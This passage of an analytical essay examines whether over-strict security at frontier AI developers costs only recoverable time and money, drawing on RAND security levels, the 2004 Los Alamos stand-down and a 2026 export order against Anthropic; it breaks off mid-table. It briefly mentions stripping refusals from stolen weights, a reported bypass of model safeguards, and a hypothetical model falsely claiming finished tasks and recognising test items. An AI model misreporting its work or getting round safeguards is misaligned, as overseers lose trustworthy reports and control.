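# Whether the costs of excessive security at AI developers are recoverable

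## The claim that too much security costs only time and money

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind spend hundreds of millions of dollars building a leading AI model. The result is a very large file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Protecting it with locked-down computers, approvals and restricted access slows researchers down. A common argument holds that developers should still err on the side of strictness, because a theft is permanent, whereas too much caution costs only time and money, which a company can recover later. Whether companies can recover them matters to the companies and to governments deciding what security to require of them.

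### What developers protect, and from whom

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. A developer obtains them by running enormous amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips and adjusting the weights until the model performs well, a process called training. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research institute RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. A thief therefore avoids nearly all of the expense. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led the RAND work, explained that the developer's other defences also stop working, because the developer cannot monitor a copy that runs on someone else's machines and the thief can remove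 built-in refusals with some further training.

Developers also hold algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how for building better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the weights report, notes that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Weights run to terabytes and can sit on a few guarded servers, but an insight may fit into a couple of sentences and is spread across code, documents and people's heads, so it can leak through an overheard phone call. Stolen weights work at once, while a stolen insight can't be run but can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

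The possible thieves range from hobbyists to the intelligence services of major powers. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, including exploiting software flaws, bribing staff and getting a spy hired. Nearly all of the experts it consulted were worried about insiders, and Nevo's arithmetic in the interview shows why. If 50 employees can read the weights, the company is 98% confident in each of them, and the risks are independent, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. Developers are recruiting people to counter the threat from states. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA, and quoted the chief executive of the intelligence firm Strider as saying that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries.

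### The five security levels

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to which attackers a system at each level can probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | One measure it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Staff log in with a second proof of identity besides a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights sit only on servers, never on laptops |
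| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Staff use the weights only through software built to hinder copying |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the system that stores the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights not in use for customers sit on a network with no outside connection |

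Higher security levels have more independent layers of defence, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and they place a greater burden on daily work. RAND considered SL5 unachievable in 2024 and did not specify which level any given model needs. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a major power that had made the theft a priority.

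Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a five-level scale for algorithmic insights, parallel to the one for weights. It is organised around compartmentalisation, which means that each person sees only the information they need for their work. A developer can aim for different levels on the two scales, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

### How far developers have got

In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025), the co-leader of a cross-industry task force on SL5, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. They do not seem to have advanced much since. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews placed both companies at or just below SL3. Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterised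 the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. That objection concerns the exact rating more than the gap in security. In its own risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using previously unknown flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no other leading developer could stop them either.

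The companies' promises for the future are also modest. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most such commitments remain voluntary. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows the companies' safety practices, compared three of these policies in an undated post, and the companies may have revised them since. Google DeepMind recommended security levels from about SL2 to about SL4, with the highest reserved for models that do AI research almost without people. OpenAI's "High" standard did not specify which attackers it was meant to stop. Anthropic said it had put in place a standard against most attackers, except some insiders and state programmes aimed specifically at the company, and it promised protection against states later.

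All three policies also allowed the companies to do less if competitors did less. Anthropic, for example, reserved the option to lower its safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without comparable protection. Companies that thought the cost of security was easy to recover would have little need for such clauses.

Some practical security measures are uncontroversial. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats "least privilege" as the first line of defence, meaning that only people who need the weights get access, and only for as long as they need it. The argument from asymmetry is about the harder decisions of how far to go beyond such basics.

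### The asymmetry argument

Under-securing means adopting less security than the asset and its likely attackers call for. Over-securing means adopting security that costs more than the protection it adds is worth. The argument compares the two mistakes:

1. No one can recall stolen weights.
2. Over-securing costs only time and money.
3. A developer can regain time and money.
4. Therefore a developer that is unsure how much security it needs should choose more.

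Parts of the argument are easier to find than the whole. RAND supports the first premise with at least one case in which a leading model of its day was "irreversibly leaked", citing press reports on models from Meta and the French company Mistral. It also comes close to the conclusion, suggesting that security measures might in future be "applied by default to potentially risky models that have not yet been assessed". It does not assert the two premises in between. On the contrary, its experts disagreed most about measures at SL4 and SL5 that threatened "significant costs to productivity, collaboration, and culture", and losses to collaboration and culture are not obviously losses of time or money.

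The first premise is sound, but how much it matters depends on what the thief wants. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that stolen weights could wipe out years of technological advantage. However, a stolen model soon falls behind the newest ones. When Rodriguez and Harris raised this point with Nevo, he accepted it for economic competition between countries but maintained that a theft could still give the thief years of advantage. He worried more about misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after the developer has released a better one.

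People who want stronger security tend to agree that its main drawback is lost time. AI Lab Watch calls SL5 very costly "especially because it would slow development". Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, relays a similar view from Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, that isolated systems, tighter supply chains and restricted staff access are necessary but could slow model development. The third premise requires that a developer could recover the lost time, and neither source says this.

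Let L be the loss from a theft, C the full cost of an extra security measure, and p the amount by which the measure lowers the probability of theft. The measure is worth adopting when p × L is greater than C. The irreversibility of a theft makes L large, but it does not show that C is small. If L is a thousand times C, the measure is worth adopting if it lowers the probability of theft by more than a tenth of a percentage point. If C includes lasting damage to the developer's research, so that L is only twenty times C, the measure must lower the probability by more than five percentage points.

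It also does not show that p is large, so the conclusion does not fully follow even if all the premises hold. A developer can be unsure about every level of security up to the highest, so "choose more" has no stopping point. If the pessimists among RAND's experts are right that nothing seriously hinders a top-priority state operation, the final and most expensive measures do very little against that attacker, and uncertainty alone does not justify buying them.

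### Excess in hindsight and unreasonable choices

Security can prove excessive without having been a mistake. If a developer limits a new model to twenty people while it tests whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, and the tests find no danger, the limit protected nothing important but was still sensible given the evidence available. By contrast, a developer that builds an expensive vault for its weights but leaves a second copy on a poorly guarded server makes an error it could have recognized at the time. RAND warns that thieves can take such extra copies however good the rest of the security is. Guarding copies of a model that the developer has already published is similarly pointless.

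The asymmetry argument applies when there is real uncertainty about the threat. It can excuse the twenty-person limit, but not the vault.

Developers may struggle to learn which of their security measures were excessive. A year without a known theft could mean that nobody tried, that the security worked, or that a thief succeeded unseen. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public, and most advanced intruders stay hidden for years. So a developer that plans to relax its rules once they prove unnecessary may have to wait a long time.

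### Objections to the middle premises

Critics can argue against premise 3 that lost speed compounds. *Implications of the AI security gap* expects strict approvals to "massively increase the research feedback cycle". This delays the results that later research builds on, so in a race the developer may fall further and further behind. Against premise 2, critics can argue that researchers who dislike the restrictions may leave for a competitor and take their experience with them. A culture of secrecy may also outlast the threat that justified it, and lifting the rules would not by itself restore the earlier openness.

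### The "security doomer"

Some people go further and doubt that strong security is worth attempting at all. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, half-jokingly calls them "security doomers" in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He means people who think that developers cannot protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth the effort. In the arithmetic above, a doomer holds that p is close to zero or that C is enormous.

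Brundage rejects the view but calls it reasonable and sets out the case for it at length. An attacker needs to succeed only once, and states will spend large sums to do so. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme reportedly cost around a billion dollars. No company, he writes, leads its closest competitor by more than a few months in the main area of competition. A company acting alone could not sustain a measure that halved the speed of its research or drove its researchers to a competitor. In his judgement, most individual measures have much smaller effects, but adopting all of them at once would be very disruptive, and extreme measures could destroy the advantage they were meant to protect.

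Muffett comes close to the doomer position in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*. He expects protecting weights to become less important over time, and compares it to failed attempts to control the Unix source code, cryptography and music copying. The comparison is imperfect because record companies sold their music to millions of people who could each copy it, whereas a developer can sell access to a model without handing over the weights.

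Brundage's own reply rests on that difference. Weights are large, and almost no one needs direct access to them. Even most of the company's researchers can send the model questions and receive answers through a controlled channel. A developer can then restrict what else passes through that channel. For example, at a limit of one megabyte per second, copying a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days, which gives defenders time to notice. It is unsettled how well such limits work in practice. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought them extremely useful and almost harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and severely damaging to it. Brundage also expects the cost of security to fall if governments and companies share the research, as happened with single sign-on, a common login system that made work both safer and easier. He admits that one important component,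 hardware that keeps weights encrypted while a model runs, was not yet ready for full-sized models when he wrote.

His optimism covers only the most important weights. Brundage suspects that the drawbacks of protecting a large share of algorithmic insights would outweigh the benefits, because people can remember them and pass them on in a sentence or two. Thiergart, who wants developers to be able to reach SL5 quickly, similarly warns that the extreme compartmentalisation of secret government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" in AI. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that security conflicts more with research when it covers insights, because protecting them at the upper security levels can mean restricting researchers' travel and communication, which are part of doing research. The benefit also varies more, since some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks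 and others for years. The asymmetry argument is therefore strongest for a small number of very capable models, whose weights a developer can protect without restricting how its researchers communicate.

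## What it means for a cost to be recoverable

People who say that a developer can recover the cost of too much security may mean that the developer can lift the rules, catch up to where it would have been, or withstand the loss. These claims are separate. A developer can lift a rule in an afternoon and still be months behind, though the delay may not matter if nothing important happened in the meantime.

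### Reversible, recoverable and compensable

A security measure is *reversible* if someone can lift it, as with a ban on researchers' travel or a rule that two people must approve each use of the weights. A cost is *recoverable* if the developer can return to the position it would have held without the measure, at bearable expense and before it matters. A loss is *compensable* if the developer can get something else that is worth as much to it. An insurance payment can fully compensate an owner for a room of ordinary laptops destroyed by fire, but no payment can do so for the only copy of ten years of laboratory notes.

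Reversibility alone does not guarantee recovery, because lifting a rule only stops the loss from growing. Suppose a rule slows research by 20% for ten weeks. The developer completes eight weeks' worth of work, so it is two weeks behind when it lifts the rule. If it returns to its old speed, it stays two weeks behind. To catch up, it must work faster than it did before the rule, and at 10% above its old speed that takes 20 weeks.

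A developer can catch up too slowly to meet a deadline. If a large customer chooses a supplier 12 weeks after the developer lifts the rule, the developer will have regained only a little over one of its two lost weeks by then, and regaining the rest later will not win that customer back. Developers rarely know such dates in advance. If a developer needs 20 weeks to catch up and estimates a 30% chance that the decisive moment will come sooner, it has at best a 70% chance of recovering the cost, even if the delay doesn't compound during a race.

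The loss also depends on whether we consider a company, a country or the world. When a researcher moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, OpenAI loses their experience but the United States keeps it. If the researcher moves abroad, the country loses it too, although the world does not. Similarly, a developer that slows down alone may fall behind a domestic competitor with little effect on the country. If all developers adopt the same rules, none falls behind the others, but everyone waits longer for the models. A government that compares the harm of a theft with the cost of preventing it should therefore not count a company's whole loss as the country's.

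A guard's wages come closest to the kind of cost that the asymmetry argument assumes. The developer can end the contract when it no longer needs the guard. It never gets the wages back, but it can replace the money with next year's revenue or new investment, so the loss is compensable. Unless the developer is short of cash, it has no deadline for replacing the money.

A postponed training run is harder to classify. Suppose a developer delays a run by a month while engineers install new controls on its chips. Unused computing time can't be stored, but the developer can run smaller experiments during the delay, or rent extra chips later to finish the run faster. It loses little if nothing depends on the date, but if a competitor releases a model that month and attracts the customers, the extra chips come too late to prevent that loss.

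A senior researcher who leaves because of a security measure may not return when the measure is lifted. The developer can hire a successor, but the successor will need time to learn what the researcher knew, including which experiments failed and were never written up. The loss is recoverable if the successor learns quickly or the researcher returns, but the developer does not control either outcome.

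### The Los Alamos stand-down of 2004

In July 2004 the director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, stopped nearly all work there to deal with lapses in safety and security. The University of California ran the laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a federal agency. The fullest account of the costs is *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

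On 7 July staff reported two classified computer disks missing, and on 14 July a laser partially blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. Laboratory officials told GAO that in both cases employees had ignored the rules and then tried to hide that they had. The director, G. Peter Nanos, responded by suspending work with classified disks and drives on 15 July and all other work the next day, except activities managers designated as critical.

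The disks had never existed. Nanos later explained to the U.S. House of Representatives that a custodian had issued two barcode labels and immediately entered them in the inventory. The employee who received the labels did not realise that they needed tracking, and staff destroyed them without telling the custodian. A check in April 2004 should have exposed the mistake, but the people responsible falsified the records. News reports citing an FBI investigation said in mid-August that there had been no disks, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004). The NNSA confirmed this on 28 January 2005.

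By then most of the laboratory was working again. Managers had divided its work into 384 activities at three levels of risk, and restarted the safest first.

| Risk level | Activities | Typical work | Cleared for normal operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 341 | Administration, unclassified computing | 75% by 31 July 2004, all by 18 August |
| 2 | 25 | Light laboratory and routine industrial work | 83% by 25 October 2004, all by 16 December |
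| 3 | 18 | Nuclear materials, classified disks and drives | 21% by 25 October 2004, 78% by 3 February 2005 |

Nanos stopped the work in two days, but restarting all of it took more than ten months, and the stand-down officially ended on 27 May 2005. For low-risk work, supervisors met every employee individually. Teams doing riskier work had to inspect their own operations, present the findings to a review board, and then get approval to restart from both Nanos and the NNSA's local manager. Classified disks and drives also needed approval from the Deputy Secretary of Energy. The last library that held them did not get permission to reopen until 27 January 2005, five months after the first reports that nothing was missing.

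The suspension could always be reversed, but not quickly. Once an organisation's directors have declared its work unsafe, someone has to produce evidence that it is safe before they can reverse that judgement. An AI developer that locked down its research after a suspected theft could have the same difficulty, even if the suspicion soon proved false.

### Two estimates of the cost

The laboratory estimated that the stand-down had cost $121 million, and the NNSA put the maximum at $370 million. GAO accepted neither figure as accurate, mainly because the laboratory had not recorded how many hours its staff spent on the stand-down.

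Instead, the laboratory had multiplied each unit's average daily labour cost by the share of its work that its managers estimated was still suspended. The NNSA could not check those estimates, so it counted a unit's entire labour cost until all of its activities had resumed. GAO gave the example of a unit that costs $10,000 a day and spends 40% of its time on low-risk work, 50% on medium-risk work and 10% on high-risk work. Once only the high-risk work was still suspended, the laboratory would count $1,000 a day and the NNSA would still count $10,000.

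The laboratory's estimate was too low, partly because it omitted much of the administrative support, which would have raised the total to about $155 million. NNSA officials said they had deliberately overestimated their own figure. Neither estimate included the cost of correcting 3,047 problems that teams could leave until after the restart, or the later costs of delayed programmes, although the NNSA thought its upper limit was high enough to cover them.

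Nobody could correct the figures afterwards. The laboratory said that reconstructing them for just the period since October 2004 would take over 16,000 staff hours and cost $1.6 million, and that the result would probably be no more accurate than the formula. In March 2006, on GAO's recommendation, the NNSA told Los Alamos and six other facilities to set up separate cost codes for any future stand-down. An AI developer that wants to measure the cost of its security rules would likewise need to start recording costs before it imposes them.

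People also disagreed about whether there had been a cost at all. Physics Today's *LANL Resumes Work, Morale Stays Low* (2004) put the cost at $4–5 million a day, whereas a laboratory spokesman said the focus on safety and security "didn't cost anything above normal operating costs". Both statements are defensible, because the laboratory would have paid its staff anyway but lost some of the work they would otherwise have done. Scientists did use the time to write papers and clear a backlog of low-risk projects. If an AI company froze its experiments for a month, its accounts might similarly show almost nothing unusual.

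The federal government reimbursed the University of California for nearly all of the stand-down's costs, though the NNSA disputed $14.3 million of them. Separately, the government cut the university's management fee by more than $5 million over the disk affair. The university therefore recovered most of its money, but taxpayers got less research for the same budget. A private AI developer would normally have no one to reimburse it.

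### What Los Alamos regained and what it lost

The managers whom GAO interviewed said that almost all of the delayed programmes had recovered by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September 2005, four months after the stand-down ended. For example, the team extending the service life of the Navy's W76 warhead completed its final design review three months late, but still expected to deliver the first refurbished warhead on time in September 2007.

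Part of the recovery came from good planning. Managers obtained exceptions for urgent experiments, reordered the others and sent staff to laboratories that were still operating. The rest came from reserves of time. Programmes dropped less important tests and some design options, and gave scientists less time to analyse results. Employees who ran computer simulations worked overtime. The team making plutonium cores for another warhead, the W88, planned to fit twelve months of production into ten.

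The laboratory had therefore kept its delivery dates by giving up some of the slack in its schedule. Officials acknowledged that if a test produced a surprising result, they would have difficulty changing a design or repeating the test without missing a date. The tests completed by late 2005 had matched predictions, so the lost slack had not yet mattered. Similarly, an AI developer could release a model on the planned day after losing the weeks it had set aside for finding the model's faults.

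The NNSA estimated that a demonstration of equipment for dismantling plutonium cores started as much as 18 months late, at an extra cost of $14 million. The laboratory also houses some of the world's strongest research magnets, and visiting scientists lost 135 or more days of magnet time, counting each idle magnet separately. Several groups had already arrived and had to fly home. The magnets worked as well as before once the laboratory reopened, but the visitors could make up the lost time only by using days that other scientists might have had.

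In some cases money or a substitute could make up for the loss. Sandia National Laboratories, which relied on Los Alamos for a component, could not build 300 planned neutron generators. Every nuclear weapon needs these generators, and they wear out. Sandia officials calculated that four extra workers would let them meet their 2009 deadline. NASA received fewer new plutonium heaters than planned for a spacecraft due to leave for Pluto in January 2006. It made up the difference with heaters left over from an earlier mission, which had decayed further, and accepted some additional risk.

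A cancelled training course was harder to replace. It was for inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and some inspectors went into the field without the training. Officials told GAO that the laboratory's reputation with the agency had suffered, and that its trainers had lost a chance to form relationships that often last an inspector's whole career.

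The harm from losing a month depended heavily on what was due. Managers let one employee stay in Greece to finish calibrating radiation detectors before the 2004 Olympics, because the work would have been useless afterwards. They also allowed a shipment of nuclear fuel to France, which officials said would otherwise have been delayed by several years and cost an extra $1 billion. But delays to research on a reactor for a Jupiter mission stopped mattering in August 2005, when NASA cancelled the programme for budgetary reasons. A developer can therefore make a broad restriction much less harmful by exempting work with real deadlines, provided it can tell which work that is.

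The evidence that programmes "recovered" has limits. GAO relied heavily on programme managers, who had an interest in showing that they were back on schedule, although it also checked schedules and requirements with the Defense Department, the laboratory's main customer. It measured recovery by milestones, which show whether a promised result arrived but not what scientists might have discovered during the stand-down. It concluded that the stand-down had barely affected the laboratory's chemical, environmental and energy research, partly because those projects had few critical deadlines. Deadlines are a poor measure of what such research lost, and much AI research also has few of them. AI developers also have competitors that keep working during a stoppage, whereas Los Alamos had no competitor trying to finish the W76 programme first.

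### Morale and departures

The stand-down badly damaged relations between the director, Nanos, and his staff. *Is There Really a Cowboy Culture of Arrogance at Los Alamos?* (Holian, 2004) quotes Nanos telling employees that anyone who thought the rules were silly should resign, and that he would restart the laboratory with ten people if necessary. Brad Lee Holian, a physicist with 32 years at the laboratory, warned that the climate of blame would discourage good recruits, drive out talented young scientists and hasten the retirement of those who could have taught them.

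Some people did leave because of it. Physics Today's *Missing Magazines Highlight Staff Distrust of Los Alamos Management* (2005) reported that Holian had decided to retire. It also reported that Larry Creamer, an engineer with 28 years of service, retired immediately when he heard rumours after a July 2004 staff meeting that his pension was at risk. Employees started a critical blog, and in February 2005 a petition called for Nanos's removal. Nanos announced his resignation in May (Dawson, 2005, *Nanos Leaves Los Alamos*), and many posts on the blog applauded.

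The retirement figures are harder to interpret. In mid-2005 the Daily Nexus, a student newspaper at the University of California, reported that 178 employees had declared their retirement that fiscal year and another 298 retirements were pending, which together could amount to a 90% increase over the previous year. The laboratory's spokesman gave a different explanation. The Department of Energy had announced in 2003 that it would open the management contract to competition, and employees worried that a new operator would offer worse benefits. Both explanations are plausible, and it is impossible to tell from the figures how much each contributed.

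The feared exodus does not seem to have followed. *No brain drain seen at Los Alamos lab* (Physics Today, 2006) reports that about 95% of employees had responded to job offers from the new management team by May 2006. A response was not necessarily an acceptance, and people who had already retired did not receive offers. The figure also counts every employee equally, whereas Holian worried about losing a smaller number of experienced scientists and promising young ones. Still, it is strong evidence against a general collapse of the workforce.

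Low morale outlasted the stand-down. In *The assault on Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2011), Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had studied weapons scientists since 1987, reported that they described morale as the worst in the laboratory's history. He treated Nanos's leadership as the second of three phases of decline, after the reaction to a suspected spying case in 1999 and before management by a for-profit company, which followed the University of California's loss of sole control. His account suggests that ending the stand-down did not restore the earlier atmosphere, but it doesn't establish how much of the decline the stand-down caused.

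### Benefits of the stand-down

The stoppage also fixed real faults. Reportable safety, security and environmental incidents had risen from 81 in the 2002 fiscal year to 98 in the year before the stoppage, and workers had nearly died in electrical accidents. The reviews found more than 3,400 problems, 430 of which had to be fixed before work could restart.

Security improved as well, even though the alarm about the disks was false. The laboratory reduced its stock of classified disks and drives from about 35,000 to 20,000, and Nanos testified to the U.S. House of Representatives that the number of rooms holding them fell from 733 to 37. About 40 trained custodians took control of media that some 4,500 employees had handled. Nanos said this simplified the scientists' work because they no longer had to maintain their own tracking systems. If he was right, part of the stand-down's cost went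 toward changes that permanently saved research time.

These benefits may not have required stopping the whole laboratory. Holian compared injury rates and found that Los Alamos had done at least as well as similar laboratories since 2000. He told Physics Today that a day each on safety and security might have been useful, but a two-month shutdown made no sense. The NNSA's local manager supported the shutdown, but had earlier discussed pausing individual facilities to deal with safety problems.

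The stand-down also left some hazards unaddressed. In March 2005 plutonium contaminated three workers who were cleaning a leaking waste tank. At the House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing *A Review of Ongoing Management Concerns at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), Representative Bart Stupak said that the radiation technician had received no retraining during the stand-down because the laboratory had exempted radiation protection as an essential programme. Exemptions reduced the cost of the stand-down, but in this case they also reduced its benefit. The stand-down was probably excessive for much of the office work and justified for some of the dangerous work, so its total cost is a poor measure of the cost of excessive security.

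### The US order of June 2026

A much shorter restriction affected an AI developer directly on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Officials had learned of a way around the safeguards that kept Fable 5 users from accessing Mythos's powerful cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique worked only in a narrow case and that other companies' public models could do similar things.

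Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the restrictions, which had lasted 18 days. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quoted the official letter, which also ended the licence requirement for "deemed exports". These include sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States, so the change covered Anthropic's foreign staff as well as its customers. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) judged the market effectively back where it had been before the order.

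The return was incomplete in some respects. Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would hand some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company. Anthropic also promised to give federal authorities its leading models to test before release, and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. These commitments, which the order had prompted, remained after it was lifted, so the company did not regain its earlier freedom to release models. They may still prove useful, since advance testing can find real weaknesses. Bove also noted that the possibility of another order could create uncertainty about Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public.

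There is no public estimate of how much research Anthropic lost. Many of its employees are foreign nationals, as Albergotti (2026) noted in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, so the restriction could have affected a large part of its research staff. But they could still use Opus 4.8, so for most of them the order probably meant working with a weaker tool for 18 days. A company can plausibly make up a loss of that size, unless something decisive happens in the same weeks.

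Researchers' departures would be harder to reverse. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that the order would convince many Chinese-born researchers at American developers to return to China. He was reacting to news of the order, before anyone could know whether they would leave. Kahn also quoted the policy expert Dean Ball, who thought the order "cartoonish" but speculated that people worried about existential risk from AI might welcome it for slowing development. Those people would see the time Anthropic lost as good for the world.

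The episode is only partial evidence about developers' own security, because a government imposed the order and Anthropic could not lift it. A developer that restricts access to its own models can choose which staff to restrict, exempt urgent work and change the rule when it causes trouble. It can also protect its weights without cutting off its customers, who bore much of the disruption in June. In those respects the order was more disruptive than a comparable internal rule would be. It also lasted only 18 days, too short a time to learn how researchers respond to restrictions they expect to last for years.

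## How much strict security slows research

The slowdown is the fraction by which security measures reduce the rate of research while they are in force. No one appears to have published a measurement of it at any AI developer, so estimates have to rest on descriptions of daily work under strict rules, on what happened to other sciences when governments tightened security, and on tests of individual security tools.

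### One experiment under light and strict security

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new training method stops a model from claiming to have finished tasks that it has not. Under light security, she asks an AI coding assistant to write the test on Monday and runs it on the company's newest model before lunch. The results look too good. A colleague on another team had the same problem last month and tells her the model can recognise the test tasks. She rewrites the tasks, runs the test again on Tuesday, and has worked through five versions by Friday.

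Under strict security, she spends Monday applying for access to the newest model, which two people must approve. She can't use a coding assistant that runs on another company's servers, because her code would leave the building, so she writes most of the test by hand. The run finishes on Wednesday. She wants to examine records of the model's internal calculations, but a file that large could hide part of the weights, so someone has to check it before it leaves the secure network, and she gets it on Thursday. The colleague who knows about the flaw works in another compartment and isn't allowed to discuss it with her. She finds the flaw herself on Friday afternoon, having completed one version instead of five.

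The week is invented, but its obstacles are ones that security specialists recommend or researchers expect. A safety researcher who described these obstacles in 2025 added that automatic systems can lock people out of their work by mistake, and that staff enjoy their jobs less when security keeps interrupting them.

How much a wait slows research depends on how long the surrounding work takes. If an experiment takes t hours and approval adds w hours, the work slows by w / (t + w). A two-hour approval slows an eight-hour experiment by 20%, but a 30-day training run by less than 0.3%. These figures apply if the researcher does nothing useful while she waits. She loses less time if she can work on a second experiment.

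The formula also leaves out the flaw that she had to rediscover. A developer can shorten the queue by paying more people to approve requests, but it can't give her the colleague's advice without opening the compartment. The delay from the queue is close to the "time and money" of the asymmetry argument. The missing advice is harder to classify, because she may never learn that it existed.

### Why safety research may suffer more

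The same safety researcher suggested that strict security could slow safety research more than capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. Few general theories predict how a model will behave, so much safety work consists of running many tests on the most powerful model available to see what goes wrong. That requires many people to have broad access to the weights that the developer most wants to guard. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal calculations, also produces large files, and the limits on outgoing data that would hinder a thief also delay their transfer.

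The argument is plausible but untested, and there are reasons to doubt it. Capabilities researchers also need the newest model, and they too lose conversations with colleagues, since compartments exist largely to hide their discoveries. Some safety methods can be tried on older or public models first. Much would depend on how the developer allocates access. If it gives twenty people access to a new model and eighteen of them work on improving it, safety research will suffer far more than if it divides the places evenly.

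Whether the developer can make up for the slowdown depends partly on which research it affects. If security slows safety research and other research equally, the developer finishes each model later but has done the same amount of safety work by then. If it slows safety research more, the developer releases the model with less of that work done, and relaxing the rules afterwards comes too late for that release. The researcher who raised this problem still thought the slowdown was worth accepting, because a stolen or sabotaged model could do far more harm.

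### The burden at each security level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts about these trade-offs for their RAND report on algorithmic insights. In May 2025 they held a two-day workshop in San Francisco, with ten participants in person and ten more contributing separately. They also conducted eight 45-minute interviews. The experts rated how feasible each type of attack was for each class of attacker, and how well security measures would stop it. The researchers then compared the two sets of ratings to find security levels that were too weak or too strong.

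The resulting report describes the burden on research in words.

| Level for insights | Examples of what it adds | Expected burden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Encrypted disks; sensitive research shared only with the teams that need it | Minimal |
| 3 | No personal devices or removable drives for AI research; controls on copying and screenshots; formal compartments | Noticeable |
| 4 | Two people needed to open the most sensitive material; no outside coding assistants; remote work only from approved places | Likely to change how the whole organisation works |
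| 5 | No remote work on protected insights; no one allowed in two of the top compartments; living quarters on site | As at level 4, with no exceptions even when systems fail |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not measure a slowdown at any level, for example by comparing a team's output before and after a new rule. Figures such as the 10% sometimes used in discussions of a race between developers are therefore assumptions. The participants were mostly security specialists. Only one had expertise in AI research and only one in AI safety, so the group was better qualified to judge whether a measure would stop a spy than how much it would slow research.

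Its experts, like those in RAND's earlier study of weights, disagreed sharply about the measures most likely to disrupt research. Those who wanted strong security generally accepted that it would be a heavy burden, and those who emphasised the burden generally accepted that the threat was real. They disagreed about whether the protection justified the burden for a particular organisation. So at levels 4 and 5, even supporters of strict security did not generally argue that the burden was small.

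Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that security-conscious companies in defence contracting and other regulated industries already work under restrictions similar to those of level 3. Level 3 is therefore unlikely to bring an AI developer to a halt, but we can't infer from these companies' experience how fast a leading developer would work under the same rules.

The effect on research of level 5's ban on belonging to two top compartments is probably the hardest to estimate. AI researchers often combine ideas from different areas. If one person knows a better way to select training data and someone in another compartment knows a better way to train on it, neither may discover that the two methods work well together. No project would miss a deadline as a result, so no one would record the loss.

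### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

The closest thing to a measurement of this slowdown comes from biology. In late 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores in the United States, infecting 22 people, five of whom died. Until then, American laboratories had to register with the government only if they shipped or received certain dangerous germs and toxins, known as select agents. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred several categories of people from handling select agents, and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 required every laboratory that possessed them to register, restrict access and accept inspections.

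Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, examined papers on anthrax and Ebola published before and after these laws. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the laws did not cover. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives their figures for papers per million dollars of funding.

| Organism | Covered by the laws | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Fall |
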